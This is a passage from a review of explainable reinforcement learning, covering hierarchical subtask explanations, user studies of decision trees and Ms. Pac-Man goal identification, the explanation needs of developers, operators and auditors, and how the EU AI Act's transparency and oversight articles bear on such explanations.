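Shu and colleagues ran a test of this kind, although they meant it to measure performance. They trained a flat policy and a hierarchical one to get a block of a given colour when it was the only block in the room, and both almost always succeeded. With other blocks present, the hierarchical policy succeeded 94 per cent of the time and the flat policy 29 per cent. "Get blue" had accurately described the flat policy's results during training, but the policy had not learned to select blocks by colour.

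Another test is to keep the state fixed and change the subtask. If the low-level controller takes the same action whatever the subtask, the subtask label doesn't explain the action. Rietz and colleagues' robot passes this test, since it turned south for one target and east for the other.

The low-level controller's reward may also include terms that the label leaves out. In Montezuma's Revenge, the controller received a penalty for losing a life. If the agent jumps over the skull on its way to the key, "to fetch the key" is a poor explanation of the jump. Qing and colleagues similarly argue that these methods in general convey the agent's overall intention but cannot measure what influenced a particular step. Reward bars for the low-level controller can provide this information.

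Labelling an action with its subtask does not explain why the agent chose that subtask. The 2022 paper *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* proposes giving users the probability of success for each subtask and for the whole task. If the hospital robot has a 95 per cent chance of fetching the key but only a 40 per cent chance of finding someone to open the door, the nurse can see why it went for the key.

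### Subtasks that nobody named

In all three systems, people defined the subtasks, which takes work and limits the explanations to distinctions the designers thought of. Other researchers let a program find the subtasks, but then somebody has to work out what each one means.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SkillTree*, cut recordings of a robot's behaviour into short segments of equal length. A neural network assigns each segment to one of a fixed number of skills, and another network learns to turn a skill and the current state into movements. A decision tree then picks a new skill every few steps. A reader can trace how the tree picks a skill, but has to watch the robot to find out what that skill does. Training the tree also adjusts the numbers that represent each skill, so a name given to a skill before this training may no longer fit.

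Language models can name subtasks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes many recent systems that use language models to split up tasks, and expects the resulting behaviours to be more interpretable because they are stated in natural language. The evidence is mixed. *SCOPE* (2025) compares subgoals from a language model with handmade ones in a text game about crafting items. Each handmade subgoal is the inventory the agent should have after making an intermediate item. The paper describes the language model's subgoals as "far less interpretable", yet the agent learned to play well with them, so good performance does not show that people can understand the subtasks.

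*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) selects subtasks by performance alone. A language model suggests several ways to divide a task into steps such as "pick up the key" and "open the door". The system trains an agent with each division and keeps the one that earns the most reward. A vision-language model then labels the active subtask by finding the description that best matches the current image. The agent's actions depend on this label, but the label may not reflect what the agent intends. For example, a door in full view might produce the label "open the door" before the agent has the key.

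*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) finds skills in unlabeled recordings and arranges them in trees. For one task in the survival game Craftax, the true structure had nine distinct trees. The method also found nine, while an older method found 499. For crafting a stone pickaxe, the method found 36 trees instead of the one true tree, and they were larger on average. The paper treats smaller trees as more interpretable, as Ringer and Tokic did with decision trees.

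Some agents built on language models have similar hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent plans and then executes, and each action is a call to a software tool.

### Tracing a hierarchy

If both controllers are readable, the subtask is a step in the trace. The reader follows the high-level tree from the state to "fetch the key", then the low-level tree from the state and the subtask to "left". In this case, the nurse can already get her answer by tracing the policy exactly.

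The trace has to include the current subtask as well as the state. Rietz and colleagues' robot may be heading for either of its two places from the same location, so a decision tree that tests only its location and the places it has already visited could not represent both courses of action. An engineer who wants to trace past decisions therefore also needs a log of the subtasks.

Usually only the upper level is readable. Lyu and colleagues' planner follows written rules and Wen and colleagues' skills come from a tree, but neural networks choose the movements in both systems. A reader can trace why the agent went to fetch the key, but not why it took a particular step on the way.

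Alikhasi and Lelis go in the opposite direction and extract subtasks from an exact tree, which they derive from a ReLU network. Each branch of the tree is a small policy, and they turn it into an option by running it for a fixed number of steps. They keep the options that would help an untrained agent find solutions by chance. For example, an agent that picks among four actions at random has a 1 in 256 chance of going right four times in a row. Adding "go right four times" as a fifth choice raises the chance to about 1 in 5. The options they keep speed up learning on new tasks, but need not correspond to anything a person would call a subtask.

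### What people make of it

According to Qing and colleagues, all the task-explaining methods in their survey rely on descriptions and examples as evidence that they are understandable. They recommend testing whether users can predict what the agent will do and how confident users are in the explanation. Rietz and colleagues likewise call a user study their most important future work.

Some evidence comes from a study of agents that play text adventures, *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021). Participants read an agent's goal and actions, with an explanation of every step, then compared this with a condensed explanation of the whole sequence and rated both from 1 to 5. The condensed explanation scored significantly higher on whether participants could understand why the agent took that sequence of actions, given its goal, and about the same on everything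 else. Most participants also said it made the agent's goals easier to understand.

The participants judged their own understanding, which people can get wrong, and they already knew the overall goal. The condensed explanations also worked less well when the system failed to pick out the most important moments. Madumal and colleagues' building task measured understanding more directly by having people choose the next action. They chose correctly far more often when the explanation included the later action that the agent was preparing for. Neither study used a hierarchical policy with named subtasks, so we still need to test whether "to fetch the key" would help the nurse predict where the robot goes next.

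## What people could do with each kind of explanation in two direct tests

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people by asking them to use it. One experiment compared complete decision trees with contrastive ones by asking people to predict what the agent would do next (action prediction). Another compared four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents by asking people which reward the agent had learned to pursue (goal identification).

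### Predicting a move in a maze

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict the moves of a player called Bob in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Bob could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. For half the questions, participants also had to memorise the policy of another player, Alice. She went up if her vertical position was below 10 and down otherwise, but stayed put if an obstacle was in the way.

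Participants saw Bob's policy $\pi$ as a decision tree in one of two forms. In a complete tree, every leaf is an action. A contrastive tree $e$ names an action only in states $s$ where Bob departs from Alice:

$$e(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq \pi_{\text{Alice}}(s) \\ \text{same as Alice} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Bob goes right if his horizontal position is below 5 and otherwise does what Alice does. The contrastive tree needs one test and two leaves, "right" and "same as Alice". The complete tree has five leaves because it must also include Alice's policy, with its checks for obstacles. But if Bob always tried to go up, the complete tree would be a single leaf, and the contrastive tree would be larger because it would have to separate out the part of the maze where Alice also tries to go up. The contrastive tree is smaller only if the two players' policies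 have a lot in common.

Narayanan and colleagues therefore varied the size of both trees. Small trees had four or five leaves and a depth of three, and large ones had nine or ten leaves and a depth of five. This gave four combinations. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination with each form of tree, and never saw the same policy twice.

The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who did not get the practice questions right within two tries, so the results describe only the people who passed. Some of those excluded may just have been careless, but a failure rate of two in five suggests that many people can't reliably read even such small trees after a short introduction.

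| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 86% | 80% | no significant difference | complete |
| small | large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| large | large | 90% | 80% | complete | no significant difference |
| large | small | 84% | 92% | no significant difference | no significant difference |

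Complete trees did better on time, perceived difficulty or both whenever they were the same size as the contrastive tree or smaller. When they were larger, they did no worse. (For the time difference between two large trees, the paper gives a p-value of 0.0074 in one place and 0.000074 in another. The test statistic fits the smaller value, and the difference is significant either way.)

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and so treated time as their main measure. Each row of the table is based on only about 50 pairs of answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

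### Why the shorter tree did not save work

Narayanan and colleagues suspect that people found it tiring to keep Alice's policy in mind. The example above supports this. If Bob is at horizontal position 12 and vertical position 14, someone with the complete tree checks the horizontal position, the vertical position and the square below, and reaches "down". Someone with the contrastive tree checks the horizontal position, reaches "same as Alice", and then has to recall her policy and apply the same two remaining checks from memory. The contrastive tree is smaller, but the reader does as much work as with the complete tree. For every combination of sizes, one of the two policies used in the experiment led to a "same as Alice" leaf.

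A contrastive tree may be more useful to someone who wants an overview of how two policies differ. The researchers asked an early group to describe Bob's strategy in words, but dropped the question because it was too vague. They also expect contrastive trees to do better against complete trees with far more than ten leaves, which people would struggle to read.

The trees in this experiment are contrastive only in that they show where Bob's behaviour differs from Alice's. They don't show what would have happened if he had done as she does. A contrastive tree for the hospital robot would show that it turns left on a wet floor where the nurse would have gone straight, but not the reason, which is the three-in-ten risk of getting stuck.

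The maze test could not have provided such a reason, because Bob had no reward to gain from any move. The researchers made up Bob's policies from random rules instead of training an agent. The result is therefore evidence against one way of shortening a policy, but it does not show whether people benefit from simulated foils, reward bars or causal explanations.

### Guessing what a Ms. Pac-Man agent was after

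Towers and colleagues started from agents that did have goals. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards:

- eat dots, with 1 point for each dot;
- eat energy pills and ghosts, with 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost;
- survive, with half a point for every step;
- lose a life, with a penalty of half a point for every step alive.

Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a moment from the game, an explanation of the agent's decision and the four possible goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

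Two of the explanations, a one-sentence description and a SARFA saliency map, covered only the agent's next action. The other two extended further ahead. One of these was a summary of expected rewards, made by splitting the agent's value by time.

The other was a dataset similarity explanation, which the same group had introduced in 2024. A program searches the record of the agent's training for a situation similar to the current one, then plays a video of what the agent did next. For the hospital robot, it might find an earlier wet morning at the same junction and show the robot turning left and delivering its parcel.

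| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training video | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got at least three answers right. By that standard, only the training videos clearly helped.

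Even with the videos, people confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. For the agent eating dots, 46 answers were "eat energy pills and ghosts" and 41 were correct. For the agent trying to lose a life, 28 answers were also "eat energy pills and ghosts", perhaps because a clip of Ms. Pac-Man running towards a ghost fits both goals.

A training video also has weaknesses as an explanation. It comes from a different game, and it may show an earlier version of the agent or one still trying out random actions. The nurse would see the detour succeed, but not what would have happened on the straight route. The study also needed a group that watched ordinary clips of the agent, because without one it is unclear how much people gained from seeing a similar situation and how much from simply seeing the agent play.

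### Why the other scores were so low

The score for expected rewards depended on the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could recognise by its negative rewards. They identified this agent 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged only about 30 per cent for the other three.

Someone who looked only at the sign would always have recognised this agent and would have guessed among three goals for the others, scoring 50 per cent overall. The participants scored well below that. The summaries contained the necessary information, but many people did not use it. Towers and colleagues consider this explanation the most technical of the four, because readers have to know what a reward is and that agents learn to maximise it.

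The sentence about the next action seemed to work for one goal, survival, where people answered correctly 46.5 per cent of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of all 400 answers for this type of explanation, so they would have been right about the surviving agent 36 per cent of the time by chance.

This was the only explanation with which people spent longer on their correct answers than on their wrong ones. Towers and colleagues suggest that people spent the extra time imagining how the action might serve each goal.

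With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent that was trying to lose a life, 37 per cent of answers were "eat dots". People saw which parts of the image influenced the agent and inferred a goal for which those parts would matter to a human player. As Towers and colleagues point out, this inference works only if the things that influence the network are the same things people would find important for that goal.

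### Feeling sure and being right

Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. They were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, but only about 38 per cent of those were correct. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for training videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones, excluding five answers at the lowest confidence level. With the sentence about the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

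Ratings of whole explanations were no more reliable, and they ranked the explanations differently from the scores. Participants thought the next-action sentence helped them understand the agent's goal almost as much as the videos did, but their scores with it were 24 percentage points lower. They rated expected rewards lowest for understanding, but this explanation had the second-best score.

The same gap appears when every explanation contains the same policy. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), 231 people predicted what a simulated self-driving car would do, with its policy written as a decision tree, a program or text. People made significantly more correct predictions with the tree than with the text, but rated a simplified version of the text as more useful than the tree. The exception was people with little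 computing experience, whose predictions improved more with the simplified text. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks. They did better with a new kind of summary than with flowcharts, but showed only a limited preference for it.

### What each task favours

Action prediction favours a traced policy, because the leaf at the end of the trace gives the action. A perfect reader with a complete tree would have made almost no mistakes in the maze. The participants still got about one answer in seven wrong, even though the trees had no more than ten leaves and the least successful recruits had already been excluded.

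Information about the future is more useful for identifying goals, because a single action usually fits several. Ms. Pac-Man may turn left to reach a dot, chase a blue ghost or escape a dangerous one, and her moves over the next few seconds narrow down the possibilities. People scored higher with both explanations that included information about the future than with the two that did not, although the advantage of expected rewards came mostly from the minus sign.

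The Ms. Pac-Man study did not test whether people can identify goals from a readable policy, because no participant was given one. The sentence about the next action is only the final step of a trace, without the tests that led to it. Participants might have done much better with a tree that used named features. If the tree sent Ms. Pac-Man towards dangerous ghosts, for instance, a reader would quickly suspect that the agent was trying to lose a life.

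A tree's usefulness also depends on which goals are being compared. The four Ms. Pac-Man agents behaved differently, so their trees would differ too. The robots in the two versions of the bridge example share one tree, so a reader who traced it would do no better than chance at telling their goals apart.

Another problem with goal identification is that its correct answers come from the training reward, which an agent may not have learned to pursue well. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes took actions that did not seem to serve the agents' goals. A participant who accurately described what such an agent was doing could still have chosen the "wrong" goal. Action prediction does not have this problem, because the correct answer is whatever the policy does.

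The two skills are also connected. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that people learning a robot's policy often explained its behaviour by referring to features of the environment, their costs and the trade-offs between them, and presents evidence that this reasoning helped them learn the policy. Knowing an agent's goal may therefore help people predict its actions when they have no tree or one too large to trace. But the extra information can also hinder them, as it seems to have done in Anderson and colleagues' tank game.

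Both experiments also used very simple settings, a small maze and an old arcade game. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a similar goal-identification test for language models, in which 20 people read four prompts with the model's responses and chose which of four objectives best described the trend in the responses. Guessing would again be right 25 per cent of the time. The study compared examples chosen by an algorithm with randomly chosen ones, so it tests how to select examples of behaviour, not whether people need more than a readable policy.

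### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies come close to comparing full explanations of a decision with contrastive ones, but they measured different things from the maze experiment. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person got full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17.

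Differences between the two studies may explain the apparent contradiction with the maze experiment, where the contrastive form was at best equal. Winikoff's explanations gave reasons, such as the robot's beliefs and preferences, and readers did not have to memorise another policy to understand them. Winikoff also measured trust and self-rated understanding, and did not ask anyone to predict an action.

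The study does show that the choice of foil matters. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios, preferred full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive version explained why it had not tossed the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff suggests that this version answered a question that people who had never expected a toss did not have.

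In their small study of causal graphs, Zhang and colleagues asked players to predict what would happen a few steps later, which is harder than naming the next action but does not require identifying a goal. The comparison with feature scores was confounded because only the players with scores could look back at earlier moments of the game. No player had the policy in readable form, whereas every participant in Qian and colleagues' study had a tree and no other kind of explanation.

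No experiment yet seems to have given some people an exact tree and others the same tree with information about rewards or consequences, then asked everyone to predict actions and identify goals. The two bridge robots would be suitable for testing goal identification. Experiments with larger trees would show whether the extra information also helps people predict actions once tracing becomes difficult, or distracts them.

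## Which explanation suits developers, domain experts, users and regulators

Most participants in those experiments were members of the public with nothing at stake. People who work with an agent, or have to live with its decisions, usually want an explanation because they have a decision of their own to make:

| Audience | What they have to decide | What they can usually read | What helps them most |
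|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | whether the agent has a fault, and where | code, charts, decision trees | a trace to find the faulty step, and a reward breakdown to find a faulty incentive |
| Domain experts | whether a strategy is sound, or worth learning | the terms of their own field | a small readable policy, and a comparison with the strategy they expected |
| Operators | whether to let the agent act or to override it | a sentence or a picture, often within seconds | the main reason for the action, and what the alternative would lead to |
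| People affected | whether to accept a decision, contest it or change something | plain language | the main reasons, and what would have changed the outcome |
| Auditors | whether the system meets a rule | documents, logs, test results | an exact trace of the policy in use, with records and tests |

Some of these pairings have evidence behind them, but most rest on argument.

### Developers looking for faults

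The best evidence on developers comes from Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*. They interviewed ten people who often use explanation methods in their work on reinforcement learning, in fields such as self-driving cars, recommender systems and wind farms. The developers wanted explanations to find wrong decisions, to learn an algorithm's limits, and to help the people who would use the system.

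One developer's car kept hitting other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the agent was treating the roundabout as an ordinary junction and looking for traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another developer saw from a saliency map that a StarCraft II agent was focusing on irrelevant background, suspected a misleading reward, and solved the problem by changing the algorithm.

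The developers also had complaints. One had copied a policy into a decision tree, which gave obvious explanations for simple actions (one unit attacked because it saw another) and clearly wrong ones for sophisticated actions. An exact tree would correct the wrong explanations but would not make the obvious ones more informative.

Another developer had a system that learned to write explanations from human examples. One of its explanations was that a car had accelerated because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer doubted that the policy could reason this way and thought the car was probably just going downhill. A developer who relied on such an explanation would overestimate the agent and look for faults in the wrong place.

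### A gearbox that engineers can check

In some projects, the audience needs an exact trace. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to select the gear in an automatic transmission. Car makers develop their software under the safety standard ISO 26262, which does not account for machine learning, so engineers still rely on look-up tables they tune by hand. Laflamme and colleagues therefore assume a neural network cannot be used in the car.

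They trained a network in simulation, with penalties for using fuel and for deviating from a set speed. The network's inputs were the car's speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. They then recorded which gear the network chose at 100 values of each input, a million combinations in all, and fitted a decision tree to these records.

The last step turns the tree into a table. Every test in the tree compares one input with a threshold, so the thresholds divide each input's range into intervals. The table has one entry for every combination of intervals. With $M$ inputs and $N_i$ thresholds for input $i$, the number of entries is

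$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{M} (N_i + 1)$$

One tree with a depth of three had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2, or 30 entries. This is the half of the table for a pedal that the driver has pressed no more than halfway, with identical rows merged:

| Engine speed (revolutions per minute) | Car up to 20.45 km/h | 20.45 to 39.54 km/h | Above 39.54 km/h |
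|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2,091 | gear 2 | gear 6 | gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| above 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 5 |

An engineer will notice the 5 in the corner, because shifting down from gear 8 at high speed with little pressure on the pedal goes against driving experience. In the simulated test drive, the original network stayed in gear 8 where the tree shifted down, so the error came from the tree's imitation of the network. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that engineers could change this entry to 8 and check whether the policy improves.

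The tree's performance on that drive was good but well short of the network's:

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults (up to 10 allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree with a depth of three | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing control logic | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree kept only about a quarter of the network's advantage in fuel economy, though it followed the set speed better. Even this somewhat overstates how well such trees perform, because Laflamme and colleagues picked the smallest tree that beat the existing logic on this drive, which they had also used to train the network. On other drives, trees of this depth generally used more fuel than the networks, and their results varied more. Trees matched their networks reliably only at a depth of about nine, which would need a much larger table.

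If a car's controller uses the table to select gears, a trace through the table is exact. A test engineer can check all 30 entries before approving the table, without needing to know what the network was doing. An auditor can do the same, and can also work out from a log of the three inputs which gear the controller should have selected at any moment.

A developer may also need to know why the tree changes gear much more often than the existing logic, which can't be learned from the table. It does so because the reward included fuel and speed but not comfort or gearbox wear. The developer might fix this by adding a penalty for each gear change, rather than by editing single entries, which would not work well.

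### Planners who asked for alternatives

Planners at a manufacturing company asked very different questions. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) interviewed the future users of a planning program to decide which questions it should answer. The program searches for a sequence of actions that meets the user's goals, and does not use reinforcement learning. Often it cannot meet all the goals at once.

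The list has six types of question. If no plan can meet all the goals the user insists on, the user can ask why and what would make a plan possible. If a plan exists but leaves out a goal, the user can ask why, whether the plan could include the goal, how to achieve it, and what would happen if they insisted on it. None of the questions is about how the program found its plan.

The program answers by working out which goals conflict. In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is that they would have to cancel the match.

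This case probably differs from the gearbox one because the planner makes a different kind of decision. The test engineer approves a fixed set of rules once, so wants to see all of them. The planner keeps revising a plan and has to know what would be lost with each revision. One interview at one company is weak evidence about domain experts in general, but a doctor choosing between treatments faces a decision more like the planner's. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a doctor has to understand a diagnostic system before relying on it, though they do not report what doctors ask for.

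Experts may also want to learn from an agent. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, its 37th move in the second game surprised him and the commentators. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, even David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reportedly could not explain the move until he looked at the program's calculations. A Go player who wants to use the idea in another game needs to know what the move achieves, which the calculations alone would not make clear.

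### Operators deciding whether to step in

Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, focuses mainly on operators. He argues that they have to judge when to trust an agent, when to take control and when to give it further advice, so they need to understand its objectives, abilities and preferences in the terms of their own work. Detailed calculations help developers, but in his view they do not give operators this understanding.

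The time available to read an explanation also matters. In an air traffic management emergency, for instance, a long explanation full of details the operator already knows may be unacceptable. Vouros gives an exhaustive trace as an example of how explanations become complex, and recommends selecting the few causes that matter in the situation. This fits the tank game, where extra information seemed to overload some non-experts. But Vouros explicitly leaves out human factors and the question of which presentations work best, so his account of what operators need is an argument rather than a finding.

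The developers in Wu and colleagues' interviews described similar needs. One described a self-driving car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian is crossing the road. The human driver has to know whether the car has calculated that a collision is impossible or has ignored the pedestrian. Another developer said that people could override a decision that came without a reasonable explanation. These are developers' accounts of what users want, and users might describe their needs differently.

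Wu and colleagues then built LangXRL, a system that gives both a cause and a purpose for an agent's choice. An example of its output is "I observed a pedestrian is moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." To find the cause, it hides objects from the agent one at a time and measures how much the agent's choice changes. To find the purpose, it hides the agent from the other road users and looks for the one whose behaviour changes most.

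This may not identify an action's purpose, because the action's largest effect may be a side effect. If the car brakes for a pedestrian and forces a lorry behind it to swerve, the system might report that the car braked to make the lorry swerve.

Seven developers and seven users of their systems tested LangXRL against an older method that learns explanations from human examples. In a driving task, the researchers altered the agents' decisions at ten moments. Developers found 87.1 per cent of these with LangXRL and 66.2 per cent with the older method. All 14 participants then drove one of the cars themselves, among others that the agents controlled. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3 per cent of attempts after using LangXRL and 68.4 per cent after using the older method. (The paper's abstract puts this improvement at 25.1 per cent, which does not fit these figures.)

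The comparison was somewhat unfair because LangXRL let people look through the agent's observations, change them and watch the effect on its behaviour, whereas the older method gave them only plain text. The improvement may have come from experimenting with the agent rather than from the sentences.

### Proposals that match methods to audiences

Surveys have tried to turn such needs into general advice. Qing and colleagues rate their four groups of methods as high or low on several properties. These are three of them:

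| What the method explains | Clarity | Easy to verify | Knowledge of reinforcement learning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | low | high | high |
| The reward | high | low | high |
| The state | high | low | low |
| The task | high | high | low |

They recommend that beginners start with the subtasks, to learn how a task is structured, and then study a readable policy. People who can already do the task, but not very well, should use explanations of the state to improve their short-term decisions and explanations of the reward to improve their long-term ones. Researchers can use all four groups of explanations, for example to redesign a reward or to see how an agent's attention shifts during training.

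The survey's ratings are based on its summaries of the methods, not on tests with users, and its advice does not always follow from them. For example, it recommends readable policies to beginners but rates them as unclear and as requiring knowledge of reinforcement learning. Experiments also contradict some of the ratings. In several studies, non-experts learned what agents valued from reward bars. Saliency maps, which explain the state, are rated as needing no special knowledge, but people who used them in the Ms. Pac-Man study did no better than guessing.

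Qing and colleagues also think of users as people who want to get better at the agent's task. The nurse does not want to deliver parcels herself, so she fits none of their groups, and neither does an auditor.

Gajcin and Dusparic cover more of the people in the first table. They say developers need explanations to check a system before it goes into use, experts need them to work with it, and non-experts need them to trust it, check that it is fair and get a different decision next time. They assign decision trees, saliency maps and hierarchical policies to developers and experts, and contrastive explanations and summaries of behaviour to everyone.

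For people affected by a decision, such as a refused loan, they favour counterfactual explanations, but they warn that suggesting unrealistic changes wastes people's time and erodes trust. Their classification is also an argument, and the maze experiment is a reason for caution about it, because its contrastive trees were no easier for lay people than complete ones.

Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations*, sort explanations by depth instead of audience. They adapted their levels from research on animal minds, which asks how much an animal understands about the intentions of others. For the hospital robot, the levels might look like this:

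- **Zero-order (reaction):** the robot turned left because the floor ahead was wet.
- **First-order (disposition):** it turned left because it was trying to deliver the parcel reliably.
- **Second-order (social):** it waited because it predicted that a porter was about to push a bed through the door.
- **Nth-order (cultural):** it let the porter go first because it believed that people expect robots to give way.
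- **Meta:** it mentioned the floor and not the battery because of the way its explanation system selects reasons.

According to Dazeley and colleagues, most research on explainable AI stays at zero-order explanations. An exact trace is also zero-order, while reward bars and subtasks can provide first-order explanations. Higher-order explanations only make sense if the agent predicts what people will do or expect. If the robot's tree just contains a rule to wait when a bed is near, a second-order explanation would describe predictions the robot does not make.

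The levels of explanation help identify which question a person is asking. They come from a theory of intentions and a literature review, so they are not evidence that people with a given amount of expertise need a particular level.

### Expertise and conversation

Few studies compare experts with novices. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of each on a program for training classifiers without writing code. Participants used charts that showed how much each feature affected the predictions. The classifiers sort rows of data into categories, so the study does not concern reinforcement learning.

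Both groups found the explanations useful. Novices tended to rate them higher, and experts were more critical of their detail and completeness, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). With so few people, this is at most weak evidence that experts want more depth. The novices' higher ratings also do not show that they understood more, since people in the Ms. Pac-Man study were often confident but wrong.

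If people need different amounts of detail, one solution is to let them ask questions. Miller recommends treating an explanation as a conversation, in which the answer depends on the question and on what the person already knows. An engineer could also ask without words, by clicking on a leaf of a decision tree to see the situations that lead to it. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes the practical development of such systems as still in its early stages.

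Fouilhé and colleagues ran the largest recent test, again with their planning program rather than reinforcement learning. They gave 131 lay people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Participants had to find the best combination of 19 goals, which were worth different numbers of points and had 224 conflicts between them. One group picked from a fixed set of questions and got answers from templates. The other group could ask questions in their own words or pick from suggestions, and language models translated between them and the program that worked out the conflicts.

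| | Fixed questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Questions asked, on average | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores did not differ significantly. The conversation group asked half as many questions, mainly because one question in ordinary language could cover several goals at once. This group also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Within it, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may be because they were more motivated.

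The study also shows how much help people need to think of questions. Lay users often struggled to do so in an earlier pilot, and in the main study the program suggested 62 per cent of the questions the conversation group asked. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the program had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check the accuracy of the language model's summaries of the answers, which matters more for safety because a fluent summary can hide a mistake.

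A similar system for the hospital robot could use the trace to answer the nurse's first question (the floor is wet) and the action values to answer a follow-up (the straight route fails three times in ten). The language model should only translate these answers, because if it makes up the reasons, the nurse is no better off than the developer with the traffic-light story.

### What the EU AI Act requires

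The law already gives some audiences a claim to explanations. The EU AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, has three relevant articles, mostly for "high-risk" systems:

- **Article 13** requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include information that helps to explain the output, where applicable.
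- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

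The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts. The date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a separate chapter that originally applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only Annex III systems, and the high-risk duties for those systems start later.

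The gearbox controller would fall outside Articles 13 and 14, because the Act leaves cars to vehicle legislation. A better example is a company that uses reinforcement learning to allocate jobs to couriers according to their past behaviour, which Annex III covers. Suppose the policy is a decision tree, and a courier with a low rating and few night shifts keeps getting badly paid jobs.

None of the three articles prescribes a method. For Article 13, the tree would be a strong start, since the company could see exactly how the system uses each piece of information. The company would still need instructions on the system's accuracy and risks, which the tree does not show.

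The manager who oversees the system under Article 14 could use a trace to spot a wrong input or a strange rule. But to decide whether to override an allocation, the manager also needs to know the system's goal and what would happen under a different allocation, such as how many more deliveries would be late. Article 14 does not explicitly require this information, but oversight seems unlikely to be effective without it.

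A complete trace may be too detailed for Article 86. The EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives some support for this, though it concerns the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Gajcin and Dusparic also cite as a source of a right to explanation. A customer had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different might be enough.

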